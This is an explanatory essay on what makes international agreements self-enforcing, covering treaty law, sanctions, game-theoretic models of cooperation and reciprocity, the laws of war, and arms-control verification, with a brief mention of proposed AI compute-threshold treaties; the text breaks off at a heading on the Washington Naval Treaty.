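# What makes international agreements self-enforcing and durable

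## Agreements without an enforcer: the basic ideas

An international agreement is self-enforcing when every party prefers to keep it, given what the others will do, without any outside enforcer. The idea matters because states have no government above them. If a builder breaks a contract, the customer can sue, and bailiffs and police can enforce the court's judgment. A state that breaks a treaty rarely faces anything comparable, so the treaty lasts only while its parties think keeping it is better than cheating or leaving. Economists, political scientists and lawyers have studied this problem for decades, often focusing on arms control and the environment.

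Writers on AI policy have recently taken up this problem too. Some propose that rival states agree on a compute threshold and limit training above it. The threshold would be a legal line set at some amount of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train an AI model. No court could force a great power to respect that line.

### How a treaty binds a state

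The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, concluded in 1969 and in force since 1980, sets out the general rules for treaties. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever it is called. Once a treaty is in force, it binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith.

A treaty can make signature alone binding, but many require ratification, a later act by which the state formally consents to be bound, in many countries after a vote in parliament. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains that, until ratification, a signature expresses willingness to continue the process. Signature also obliges the state to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, though the state can end this duty by making clear that it does not intend to join. Countries that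 did not sign can join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification, according to WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property.

Ratified treaties may not take effect immediately. Many contain a minimum participation clause, under which the agreement takes effect only once a stated number or share of countries has joined. The Vienna Convention needed thirty-five ratifications or accessions, which took more than ten years to collect. A treaty creates no obligations for states outside it without their consent.

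The right to withdraw from a treaty depends mostly on its text. A party may withdraw on the terms the treaty lays down, or at any time if all the other parties agree. If the text doesn't mention withdrawal, the Convention allows it only if the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the withdrawing party must give twelve months' notice.

When a party to a treaty cheats, the Convention mainly permits the other parties to stop meeting their own obligations. The breach must be material, meaning that it repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to its purpose. In a two-party treaty, the victim may then suspend or end the treaty. In a treaty with many parties, the others may do so only by unanimous agreement, although a state that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any innocent party may also suspend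 its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position, as a secret arsenal might under a disarmament treaty. If the accused state objects, the dispute can go to a conciliation commission, whose report is not binding.

### Why courts and sanctions rarely compel a powerful state

The International Court of Justice, the principal judicial organ of the United Nations, settles legal disputes between states, but it can hear a case only if the states involved have consented. They may consent for a single dispute, through a clause in a treaty (over 300 treaties have one), or by a general declaration in advance. Garay, Hathaway and Zhang (2025), in *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma*, count seventy-four states that have made such a declaration. A declaration applies only to disputes with other states that have made one, and states can attach reservations that exclude whole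 categories of dispute.

If the court rules, its judgment is final and binding on the parties. If the loser ignores it, the winner can turn to the UN Security Council, which under Article 94 of the UN Charter, in *Chapter XIV*, "may, if it deems necessary" take measures. Garay and colleagues report that the Council has never done so. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto a resolution, so they can block enforcement against themselves and their friends. After the court ruled against the United States in June 1986 over its military activities in and against Nicaragua, a draft resolution called for "full and immediate compliance". The United States vetoed it, according to Security Council Report, an organisation that tracks the Council's work.

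Garay and colleagues find that states nonetheless obey most of the court's final judgments, but obey its interim orders much less reliably. A government that consented to the court's jurisdiction may care more about ending the dispute than winning it, or may need the court for a future dispute. These self-interested reasons to comply are weakest when the stakes are highest.

Economic sanctions are the other obvious tool. Iacoviello (2025), in *International Economic Sanctions*, defines them as the withdrawal of normal trade and financial relations to punish another country, and sets out the conditions for them to change that country's behaviour. The countries imposing sanctions must be able to bear their losses for longer than the target can bear its own. The target must believe that the sanctions will end if it complies, and it must lack other places to buy and sell. When Italy invaded Ethiopia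 in 1935, the League of Nations restricted Italy's credit and trade but left out oil, because members feared hurting their own economies and widening the war. Italy adapted, and the coalition gave up.

Sanctions sometimes work. Iacoviello credits those against South Africa with helping to end apartheid. But a large economy can usually do more harm to the states punishing it and find more alternative partners, so the biggest states are the hardest to coerce this way. Punishing also hurts the states that do it, and each member of a coalition would rather leave it to the others.

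### Joining, complying, depth and effect

People who call a treaty a success may mean different things. Participation is a state's decision to join an agreement and stay in it. Compliance means that a member does what the agreement requires. Depth is how far the agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Effect is whether the agreement solves or at least reduces the problem that prompted it.

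Countries can comply fully with a treaty that does not change their behavior. In a hypothetical case, ten countries fish the same sea. Each lands 100,000 tonnes a year, a million tonnes in all, but the stock can survive a catch of only 700,000. Six of them agree to a treaty that caps each member at 110,000 tonnes. Inspectors visit the ports every year and find all six under the cap. Compliance is perfect, but the cap is above what members already caught, so the treaty does not reduce the total catch and the stock collapses.

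The table varies the cap and the behaviour of the countries.

| Version of the treaty | Members keeping the cap | Total catch (tonnes) | Does the stock survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 110,000 | 6 of 6 | 1,000,000 | No |
| Cap of 40,000 | 6 of 6 | 640,000 | Yes |
| Cap of 40,000; one member cheats and lands 70,000 | 5 of 6 | 670,000 | Yes |
| Cap of 40,000; the four outsiders each raise their catch to 130,000 | 6 of 6 | 760,000 | No |

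Of the three treaties, only the one that a country violates saves the fish, even though the other two have perfect compliance. We can therefore learn very little from a compliance rate alone, because the easiest way to get a high one is to require nothing. Depth is harder to measure than compliance because it depends on what countries would have done without the treaty, which nobody observes. If rising fuel prices would have kept most boats in port anyway, and each country would have landed only 40,000 tonnes, then the strict cap has no depth either, although people will still credit the treaty for the small catch.

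Participation and compliance also differ in timing. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024), an economist's survey of models of climate agreements, points out that a country decides on membership at the start but decides whether to comply every day. Everyone can see who has stayed out, but a member that cheats can expect the others to keep their promises until they notice, so compliance can be harder to secure than participation. Compliance therefore depends heavily on verification, which is how parties check that others are complying, and on the response window, the time between the start of a violation and the point when the other parties can no longer respond usefully.

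### The two-state game

Game theory can help show when a promise will hold. Suppose two states, A and B, have agreed not to build a certain weapon. Each must choose whether to keep the promise (cooperate) or build in secret (defect), without knowing what the other has chosen. A state's payoff is T = 5 if it alone defects, C = 3 if both cooperate, N = 1 if both defect, and S = 0 if it alone cooperates. Higher numbers mean outcomes the state prefers.

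| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So A does better by defecting whatever B does, and B can reason in the same way. Both defect and get 1 each, though each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

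This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which the payoffs rank T, C, N, S from best to worst. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. The only one here is mutual defection, where a state that switches to cooperation drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either state can go from 3 to 5 by defecting.

An enforcer would solve the problem. Suppose a court could fine any defector 3 points. Defecting against a cooperator would then yield 2 points instead of 5, less than the 3 from cooperating. Defecting against a defector would yield −2, less than the 0 from cooperating. Both states would therefore keep the agreement. Domestic contract law works roughly this way, but nobody reliably enforces such penalties between states.

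If the weapon is instead expensive and not much use against a rival who has none, T might fall from 5 to 2 while the other payoffs stay the same. C is now the best outcome for both states. A prefers to cooperate if it expects B to cooperate (3 against 2), but still prefers to defect if it expects B to defect (1 against 0). The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and both states do better under the first. This is a stag hunt, or trust dilemma. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone, so a hunter who doubts his partner goes after the hare.

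Whether A does better by cooperating depends on how likely A thinks B is to cooperate. Let p be that probability. A's expected payoff is 3p from cooperating and 2p + 1(1 − p) = p + 1 from defecting, so cooperation is better when p is above one half. If being the only one to cooperate were a disaster, with S = −4 instead of 0, p would have to be above five sixths. Two governments can therefore both want the agreement to work and still fail to keep it, because neither is confident enough that the other will cooperate.

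The same treaty text thus needs different support in the two games. In a stag hunt, good information may be enough, because A has reason to keep its word once inspectors show that B has kept its own. In a prisoner's dilemma, that information alone doesn't hold A to its promise, since A now knows it can get 5 by cheating. Cheating must have consequences, and inspection helps only by making a response possible. The two states may not even be in the same game. If B has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and A those of a stag hunt, B will defect, and A will expect this and defect too, even though it would prefer to cooperate if B did.

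Such models leave a lot out. Harstad treats each country as a single decision maker, though governments contain factions and lose elections. Harstad also sets aside altruism and irrationality, arguing that these are harder to observe in hard-nosed international policymaking. The payoffs explain why a state might be tempted to break a treaty, but some states break treaties without being tempted, because the wording was vague or they lacked the means to comply.

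### More states and a longer future

When many states are involved, the temptation is to free ride, which means benefiting from others' restraint without sharing the burden. The four outsiders in the fishing example free ride when they keep fishing a stock that the six members have spared. They aren't breaking a promise, because they never made one. Theorists study whether membership will hold by looking for a stable coalition, a group that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In many models, this group is small.

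Members can offer an outsider a side payment, meaning money, technology or another benefit that makes joining worthwhile. If joining would cost a seventh fishing nation 5 million dollars a year and its restraint would be worth 8 million to the six members, they can pay it 6 million and both sides gain. But other countries may then hold out for payments of their own.

States also have to agree on exactly what to promise. Two armies looking for a ceasefire line may pick a river, although a line a mile beyond it would serve one of them better and the other no worse. The river is a focal point, a solution that parties converge on because it stands out rather than because it gives them a better outcome. Writers often call such a rule salient. Issue salience is a different concept, meaning how much attention and importance governments and publics give an issue. The two kinds of salience do not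 always occur together. An obscure fisheries agreement, for example, may contain a very clear rule.

Lastly, states usually deal with each other repeatedly. The discount factor, written δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a state gives to the next period's payoff relative to this period's. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 next year is worth 2.7 today; with δ = 0.5, it is worth 1.5. A government has a low δ if it expects to lose office soon or doubts that the agreement will survive the year regardless of what the government does. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a state that cheats gains immediately (5 instead of 3) but loses later if the other side stops cooperating (1 instead of 3). Reciprocity means answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. Whether it can sustain an agreement depends on how much weight states give to that later loss.

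## Reciprocity: when the threat of retaliation keeps states compliant

In this version of the weapons agreement, the payoffs are still T = 5, C = 3, N = 1 and S = 0, but A and B face the same choice every year, with no known final year. Each follows a rule that game theorists call the grim trigger, under which it keeps the promise until somebody breaks it, then builds weapons forever.

A state that keeps the promise gets C every year, a stream worth C + δC + δ²C + …, which adds up to C/(1 − δ). A state that cheats gets T this year and N in every later year, which is worth T + δN/(1 − δ). Keeping the promise is at least as good when

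C/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δN/(1 − δ),

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − N).

With the payoffs above, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At δ = 0.9, keeping the promise is worth 30 and cheating is worth 14. At δ = 0.4, the figures are 5 and about 5.7, so a state will cheat even though it knows that punishment is certain and permanent.

Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If state A expects state B to build weapons every year regardless of what A does, A's best choice is to build them too, however much it cares about the future.

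In the 1980s several political scientists built a theory of international cooperation on this result. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1997) traces the argument to Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane, among others. They argued that states usually meet again, in reply to colleagues who thought that prisoner's dilemmas between states would nearly always end badly. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) gives the example of two rivals that may leave each other's spy satellites alone because each knows that if it shoots one down, it will lose its own. International institutions can help by making future dealings more regular and spreading information about who is complying.

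The satellite bargain is an example of specific reciprocity, in which particular partners exchange things of roughly equal value and each can respond to a breach by withholding its side of the exchange. Under diffuse reciprocity, a state does its share for a group and expects the group to treat it fairly over time, without a matching return for each act. This leaves states with less to keep track of, but no particular member has to respond when someone cheats.

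### Slow or uncertain detection

So far the victim has responded after one year. Suppose it takes d years, during which the cheat collects T every year. The condition becomes

δ^d ≥ (T − C)/(T − N).

| Years before the other side responds | Lowest δ that deters cheating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

Fearon derives the same relationship in continuous time and points out that if states could detect and answer a violation instantly, cheating would bring no short-term gain and there would be no enforcement problem. The delay, d, includes the time taken to respond as well as the time taken to detect the violation. If inspectors find a violation after one year and the victim's government then argues for three years about whether the evidence is good enough, d is four.

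The formula also assumes that retaliation can still harm the cheating state when it comes. If that state can finish its weapon in three years and then dictate terms, a response in the fourth year comes too late. Its later payoff is then no longer 1 and may well be higher than 3, in which case it will cheat whatever the value of δ.

Some violations go undetected. Suppose the other side detects a given year's violation with probability q, and a violation it misses has no consequences. With the same payoffs, the threshold is then 1/(1 + q). It rises from 0.5 when detection is certain to 0.67 when the probability is one half, and to 0.8 when it is one quarter. Harstad adds imperfect detection to a climate model in a similar way and concludes that better monitoring lets countries agree to deeper cuts.

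### How long to punish

The grim trigger deters well, but it is dangerous when governments make mistakes, because one false alarm ends the agreement forever. An alternative is to suspend cooperation for a few years and then resume it.

In the example, a state that cheats gains 2 in the first year and loses 2 in each year of punishment. A single year of punishment is never quite enough to deter cheating, because the loss comes later and so counts for less. Longer punishments work if states are patient enough.

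| Response to a violation | Lowest δ that deters cheating (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Stop cooperating for one year | No value below 1 |
| Stop for two years | 0.62 |
| Stop for three years | 0.54 |
| Stop forever | 0.50 |

Most of the deterrent effect comes from the first few years of punishment. If δ is 0.7, a two-year suspension is enough to deter violations, and it does far less damage than the grim trigger when an accusation is wrong.

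Tit-for-tat, the best-known rule, is to cooperate at first and then do whatever the other side did last time. If A cheats once and both sides then follow the rule, B defects in reply the next year, A defects the year after, and they take turns forever, in what Axelrod called an "unending echo of alternating defections". Barrett uses this to argue that tit-for-tat isn't a credible threat, and the numbers here support that argument. If δ is above two thirds, B does better to let A's first violation pass than to start the cycle, and if δ is below two thirds, A does better to cheat in the first place.

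### When the victims would rather forgive

The grim trigger has a related weakness. Suppose A cheats and the two states begin their endless punishment, getting 1 each per year. Neither gains by returning to cooperation alone, so the threat passes the usual test of game theory. But either government can propose ending the punishment and going back to 3 each, and both would gain if they agreed. If A foresees this, the threat of permanent punishment will not deter it.

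An agreement is renegotiation-proof when the parties would not, after a violation, all prefer to drop the punishment and start again. This requires that at least one punisher do better during the punishment than by forgiving. Barrett examines the Getting-Even rule, under which a country cooperates unless it has defected less often than one of the others. After A cheats once, A must cooperate for a year while B defects, which gives A 0 and B 5. B prefers this to forgiving, which would give it only 3, and A accepts the bad year because it restores cooperation. With these payoffs, the rule deters cheating when δ is at least two thirds.

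This works well for two states and much less well for many. In one example of an environmental problem, each country that cooperates gives up 4 and provides a benefit worth 3 to every country, itself included. If one country cheats and then does a year of penance, the others defect during that year and each gets 3 from the offender's efforts. If they forgave the offender instead, everyone would cooperate at once, and each would get 2 if there were two countries but 5 if there were three. With three or more countries, the others therefore do better by forgiving than by punishing.

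| Number of countries | Each punisher's payoff while it punishes | Each one's payoff if all forgive |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 3 | 11 |

With three or more countries, the victims prefer to forgive, so the threat of retaliation isn't credible and full cooperation fails, no matter how patient the countries are. In this version of Barrett's model, the number of countries that can sustain full cooperation is at most one plus the ratio of the cost of cooperating to the benefit it provides to each country. Here the ratio is 4/3, so the limit is two countries.

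Larger groups can sometimes sustain full cooperation. If cooperating costs a country 149 and gives every country a benefit of 1, as many as 150 countries can all cooperate. Each then receives 150 at a cost of 149, for a net gain of 1. Victims of a defection can credibly threaten to abandon the treaty because they would lose so little by doing so. Barrett concludes that states can sustain full cooperation worldwide only when the total gains from it are small. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994), an earlier paper that also used a renegotiation-proof repeated game, found that when many countries share a resource, agreements could do little to improve on the outcome without cooperation.

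These results depend on the strong assumptions that countries are identical, that the benefits of cooperation reach everyone, and that the only punishment is to stop cooperating. The 1997 paper also covers only when full cooperation is possible, with little on partial cooperation. Still, the argument identifies a real problem with collective threats. If a group threatens to abandon a valuable treaty when one member cheats, carrying out the threat would hurt the group itself, so the threat is less credible the more valuable the treaty is.

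### Reducing the temptation to cheat

Countries can also change what they promise, or what they gain by breaking it. Harstad studies a climate treaty in which each country chooses how much to cut its emissions. The benefit to the others rises in proportion to the cut, while the country's own cost rises faster and faster. If any country falls short, all cuts stop forever. The cuts that are best for the members as a group are then self-enforcing if the discount factor δ is at least one half.

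If members are less patient, so that δ is below 0.5, they can still sustain a treaty with smaller cuts. The deepest cut they will keep to is 2δ times the one they would prefer, so at δ = 0.4 they can sustain 80% of it. Harstad's calculation assumes that members would abandon all their cuts after one violation, which Barrett doubts they would do in a large group.

In a fuller version of the model, countries first invest in green technology and then decide how much to emit. A country with plenty of wind and solar power gains less by burning extra coal, so it is less likely to cheat on its emissions. If the temptation to emit threatens the treaty, the best self-enforcing agreement requires countries to invest more in green technology than their emission targets alone would justify. It may also limit investment in technologies such as drilling, which make cheating more attractive.

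The opposite can happen when investment is cheap and provides most of the solution to the climate problem. Countries may then be tempted to cheat on investment rather than on emissions, and the others must be able to deter them by threatening to emit a lot. A country that has already built a clean energy system would gain little by carrying out that threat, so the best agreement holds investment down to keep the threat credible. This odd conclusion follows from making pollution the only punishment.

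In practice, the threat of retaliation may be too weak to keep a government compliant. Harstad notes that Canada found it costly to comply with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and withdrew in 2011.

### A long future makes bargaining harder

A long future together (a high δ) makes states' promises easier to enforce, but Fearon points out that it also has a drawback. States have to settle on an agreement before they can enforce it, and there are nearly always several that both sides prefer to no agreement but rank differently.

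In Fearon's model, two states first bargain over which of two deals to adopt, then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the deal they choose. They bargain by holding out, each enduring the losses of having no agreement in the hope that the other gives in first. If they expect to live with the terms for decades, both hold out longer, because the winner will benefit from the better deal every year and because an agreement next year is worth nearly as much to them as one today.

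Fearon works through a case in which a state's gain over having no agreement is 20% larger under the better deal than under the worse one. In the equilibrium with the longest delays, the states have about a 63% chance of agreeing within a year if their leaders discount the future by 10% a year. If leaders discount it by only 5%, the chance falls to about 39%, and the average delay doubles from one year to two. These more patient states would take longer to reach an agreement, though they would find it easier to keep.

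The model implies that states should settle more quickly when the benefits of cooperating will last only a short time. It also implies that the side that suffers less without an agreement can hold out longer, and so tends to get its way.

The result is less certain than the enforcement condition because it assumes a choice between two fixed deals. When negotiators can compromise and know each other's interests, models typically predict immediate agreement. Some models again predict long standoffs if negotiators don't know each other's interests, because a state may hold out to show that it can withstand the delay.

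Fearon also argues that governments have little reason to negotiate seriously if they expect that nobody could enforce an agreement. The negotiations that historians can study are therefore mostly ones in which enforcement looked feasible, and these will tend to show diplomats arguing about terms rather than worrying about cheating. Cheating could still be an obstacle to cooperation, since the prospect of it may have prevented other negotiations from starting.

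### Retaliation in wartime

The laws of war are a severe test of reciprocity because the parties are already fighting and have no higher sanction left. Reciprocity is also part of the law. According to *Reciprocity and the Law of War* (2009), these rules developed as obligations between parties with parallel legal commitments, and they allow a party to suspend compliance when the other side breaches them.

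Morrow, in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), argues that publicly accepted treaties work because they give enemies a reason to enforce them on each other. *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009), a draft of the book that grew out of this research, describes the data. Morrow and his assistants took the interstate wars from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991 and paired each state with every enemy it fought. They then judged how it had treated that enemy in nine areas, including prisoners of war, civilians, chemical and biological weapons, and aerial bombing. Of the 947 cases with enough evidence to grade, 41% showed full compliance, 32% high compliance, and 21% low compliance. In the other 6%, the state committed major violations so often that the rule hardly mattered.

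Enemies tended to behave alike. Morrow compares the two sides' grades in 1,066 observations, counting each pair of enemies twice. The grades were identical in 580 of these (54%), compared with about 32% expected for two cases drawn at random from the 947. They were within one level of each other in over 90% of the observations.

States responded to their enemy's conduct between 28 and 162% more strongly when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty. In those cases, an enemy's shift from full compliance to none lowered a state's own compliance by about one level. Compliance also varied by issue. It was highest on chemical and biological weapons and lowest on the treatment of civilians, a gap of about one level as well.

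This is good evidence that reciprocity operates even between enemies, but it doesn't show a precise mechanism. Morrow says the process is not tit-for-tat, because responses often fail to match the violations that prompt them. Each grade covers a whole war, so it cannot show who acted first and who was retaliating. Both armies may also behave badly because the war is especially brutal. Morrow's statistical models control for the war's intensity and replace the enemy's conduct with an estimate meant to remove the influence of the state's own behaviour. The pattern still holds. A dated list of violations would be more convincing, but nobody can compile one for most wars.

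Chilton's *The Laws of War and Public Opinion* used a survey experiment to test whether public opinion creates pressure to comply with the laws of war. The results gave qualified support to the idea that democracies may comply when they expect the other side to do the same. However, the experiment measured only public opinion, which a government at war may not follow.

### Where retaliation does not work

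Reciprocity works best when a government controls the conduct it has promised to restrain. Soldiers can use chemical weapons only if their commanders supply them, but any soldier can shoot a prisoner. Morrow thinks this difference in control explains much of why compliance varies between issues. When individual soldiers commit atrocities against orders, the enemy may mistake this for official policy and respond in kind, and the two armies can fall into a cycle of retaliation that neither government wanted.

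The threat of retaliation also depends on the victim's ability to carry it out. In the Second World War, Allied submarines attacked Italian merchant ships, and Italy had no real chance to do the same. North Korea could not respond in kind to the bombing of its cities in the Korean War. Civilians are in the weakest position, since they usually cannot retaliate against an army that mistreats them.

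In other cases the threat is real but too weak. In *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, a comment on the finished book, Posner points out that a state may gain from ignoring a rule even if its enemy ignores it too. In the notation used here, N is then higher than C. The state would rather have no rule at all, so the threat to stop cooperating does not deter it.

Retaliation can also harm the country that carries it out, or uninvolved countries. If one member of a climate treaty cheats and the others respond by emitting more, they damage the climate for themselves and for every country that kept its word. Trade penalties can target a single country, which is one reason some environmental treaties use them. A treaty between two military rivals has less of this problem. If B rearms after A cheats, B protects itself (N = 1 instead of S = 0), so A has good reason to expect B to rearm.

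Finally, retaliation may fall on people who cannot change the conduct it is meant to stop. In 1942 Japan made air raids on its territory punishable by death or long imprisonment. A Japanese colonel later testified that the purpose was to deter further raids and frighten American mothers into starting an anti-war movement. The raids continued, and in June 1945 American bombers destroyed 22% of the buildings in the city of Fukuoka. On 15 August, after hearing the Emperor announce Japan's surrender, the colonel and other officers took seventeen captured American airmen outside the city and beheaded them.

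## Detection and exposure: what arms-control agreements show

The threat of retaliation depends on verification, which in arms control takes three steps. First, the parties collect information from satellites, spies, inspectors and each other's declarations. They then judge whether the activity they have found violates the treaty and whether it matters militarily. Finally, they respond early enough for the response to be effective.

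### Catching a violation in time

Suppose a treaty allows two rival countries 1,000 missiles each, and one secretly builds 50 extra a year. The second country would be in danger only if it fell 400 behind, which would take eight years. Its inspectors have only a 30% chance of noticing the extra missiles in any given year, but they have about a 94% chance of noticing within eight years. If the second country needs three years to build missiles of its own, its inspectors must notice within five, and they still have an 83% chance of doing so.

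Suppose instead that the treaty bans missiles altogether, and 50 would be enough to dictate terms. A cheater needs only one year to build them. The same inspectors have a 30% chance of catching it in that time, and the victim then has no time to build anything. This treaty needs excellent inspections and probably a faster response, whereas the first can survive poor inspections because a violation takes years to become dangerous. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, apply the same reasoning to nuclear weapons. A limit of a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden warheads change the balance of power much less when both sides have many.

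The third step is often the hardest politically. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), in a paper critical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The complaint is partisan, but it fits the earlier finding that victims who value an agreement may prefer to forgive violations.

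### What else the inspectors see

States seldom let inspectors in to detect cheating on arms-control agreements, although the potential savings from arms control are huge. The world spent about 2.7 trillion dollars on its armed forces in 2016, roughly 2.2% of world output. Coe and Vaynman argue that the main obstacle is what inspections reveal besides cheating. An inspector who visits a base to count missiles also learns where the base is weak and how to attack it.

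In their model, state B could build a new weapon and state A wants to stop it. A can attack, start an arms race, or offer B a better share of whatever they are arguing about in return for restraint. Let λ be the chance that a year of secret work gives B the weapon, and q the chance that A detects a year's work that has not yet succeeded. (If the work succeeds, A finds out anyway, because B wants to show off its new strength.) A deal can deter B from cheating in secret if

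δ[λ + q(1 − λ)]V ≥ δλG − k,

where V is what the two sides together save by avoiding conflict, G is what B would gain from having the weapon, and k is the cost of a year's work on it. The left side is the most that B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is its temptation to cheat.

For example, suppose everything in dispute is worth 100 over time. If the two states fight now, A can expect 50 and B 30, and the war destroys the other 20. The weapon would raise what B can expect from a war to 80. V is 20 and G is 50. With δ = 0.9, k = 1 and λ = 0.2, B keeps the deal if q is at least 0.31. If B could build the weapon faster, with λ = 0.4, q would have to be at least 0.91.

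Detection never has to be certain in this model, provided inspections reveal only whether B is cheating. A deal is possible even if B could arm quickly and A would respond slowly. With good enough monitoring, A would be no worse off if B cheated than if there had been no deal, and both sides avoid the losses from conflict while the deal lasts.

Inspections cause difficulty when they improve A's prospects in a war. B can always expel the inspectors and arm openly, which in this example is worth about 35 to B, so a deal must give B at least that much. The rest is enough to keep A from attacking only if A's prospects in a war are no higher than about 61.

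The table compares two versions of B, with λ = 0.2. The sites that inspectors need to visit hold few other secrets in one version and many in the other. Any gain in A's prospects from inspections reduces B's by the same amount.

| Inspections | Chance of detecting a year's cheating | A's prospects in war: few secrets | Result | A's prospects in war: many secrets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
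| None, only satellites and spies | 0.10 | 50 | B would cheat | 50 | B would cheat |
| Declared sites, with long notice | 0.20 | 52 | B would cheat | 56 | B would cheat |
| Declared sites, at short notice | 0.50 | 55 | Both keep the deal | 64 | A would attack |
| Anywhere, at any time | 0.95 | 65 | A would attack | 80 | A would attack |

When there are few secrets to expose, both states accept the same inspections only within a narrow range, because weaker inspections fail to deter B and much stronger ones tempt A. When there are many secrets, no level of inspection works. Exposure also makes the weapon more attractive to B, so the detection rate needed to deter B rises slightly, to 0.37 in the row where the deal works.

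States can try to widen the zone by using a neutral inspector who reports only whether B has complied, though B must trust that the inspector isn't working for A. Better satellites also help because A can use them without entering B's territory. Coe and Vaynman also expect open societies to find arms control easier with each other, since outsiders already know much of what an inspector might reveal.

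### Promises a stronger state cannot make

B could promise that, if it builds the weapon, it will never use it to demand more, but A would not believe this. Once B can expect 80 from a war, it has no reason to accept a settlement worth 30. A may therefore attack now, while it is still stronger, even though the war destroys 20 that the two could have shared.

Political scientists call it a commitment problem when a state that expects to become stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later, because nobody will be able to hold it to that promise. The declining state may therefore prefer to fight now rather than accept a worse bargain later. An arms limit helps by preventing the shift in power, so the promise is no longer needed.

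Inspections can create the same problem in the other direction, because they make A stronger and A cannot promise to ignore what its inspectors have learned. In both cases, the two states may accept today's terms and object only to what one of them will be able to do later.

A treaty can also prevent only the shifts it covers. The balance changes even though everyone complies if one party's economy grows faster, a new technology makes the limited weapon less useful, or a third country builds up its own forces. A state that expects to gain from such changes has reason to avoid permanent limits, and a state that expects to lose may want to renegotiate or leave.

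### Iraq and the wider evidence

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case of inspections too dangerous to accept. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes, although it planned to resume them when sanctions ended. To confirm the suspension, inspectors needed access to the presidential palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for concealing the programmes.

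But Saddam Hussein lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him. The United States was encouraging plots to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Almost every visit Iraq obstructed was to a site of this kind. American officials generally took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this conflict between transparency and security, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. The evidence supports the claim about inspections better than the claim about the war. The US government had spent years trying to remove Saddam and might still have wanted him gone even if inspectors had reported no banned weapons.

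Their other cases are the great powers between the world wars and the two superpowers in the Cold War. The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That makes the cases important, but it doesn't mean that fear of inspection caused all that spending. The three settings were also chosen, so they aren't a random sample of failed negotiations. The argument rests mainly on what officials wrote and said at the time, including in private, and some of them may have cited security to avoid a deal they disliked anyway.

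Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* stresses that both sides must first be open to a deal, and that technical work on verification matters only after that. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman has since argued that domestic uncertainty, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible. Politics could then explain when negotiations begin, while the conflict over inspections explains which deals survive them.

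### Weapons that resemble ordinary technology

Nearly every weapon shares some technology with civilian life. How hard a weapon is to inspect depends partly on how easily an observer can tell its military uses from civilian ones. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like civilian ones, so inspectors must examine drones more closely.

The other difference is how widely armed forces and businesses use the technology. A nuclear plant is expensive and usually isolated, so an inspector there learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. But an inspector in a drone factory may learn about many other military systems and about valuable commercial designs.

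Political scientists have applied these two tests to twenty-four weapons technologies, some of which changed category over time.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles after 1970: agreements with few technical obstacles | Warships and combat aircraft: agreements that rely on spying or restrict where inspectors go |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and modern satellites: almost no agreements |

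Satellites moved from the easiest category for arms control to the hardest. In the 1960s, American intelligence could identify the purpose of most Soviet satellites, and the two superpowers agreed in 1967 not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite could either repair or sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but struggled to show how Moscow could verify that the shuttle was harmless. They also feared that inspections would reveal their most sensitive military secrets, and three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

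The same nuclear plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, so satellites aren't enough and inspectors have to go inside. In 1967, West Germany worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from its civilian nuclear programme. But it also saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb, which gave the Soviets less reason to attack.

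The pattern is plausible, but the evidence is uneven. Sixteen of the twenty-nine episodes fall in one category, weapons that are easy to distinguish and widely used, and only two fall in the easiest category. Researchers who sort the technologies also know which negotiations failed, which may bias their sorting. Governments may also have rejected limits on drones or cyber weapons because they expected to benefit from using these weapons.

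### The Washington Naval Treaty

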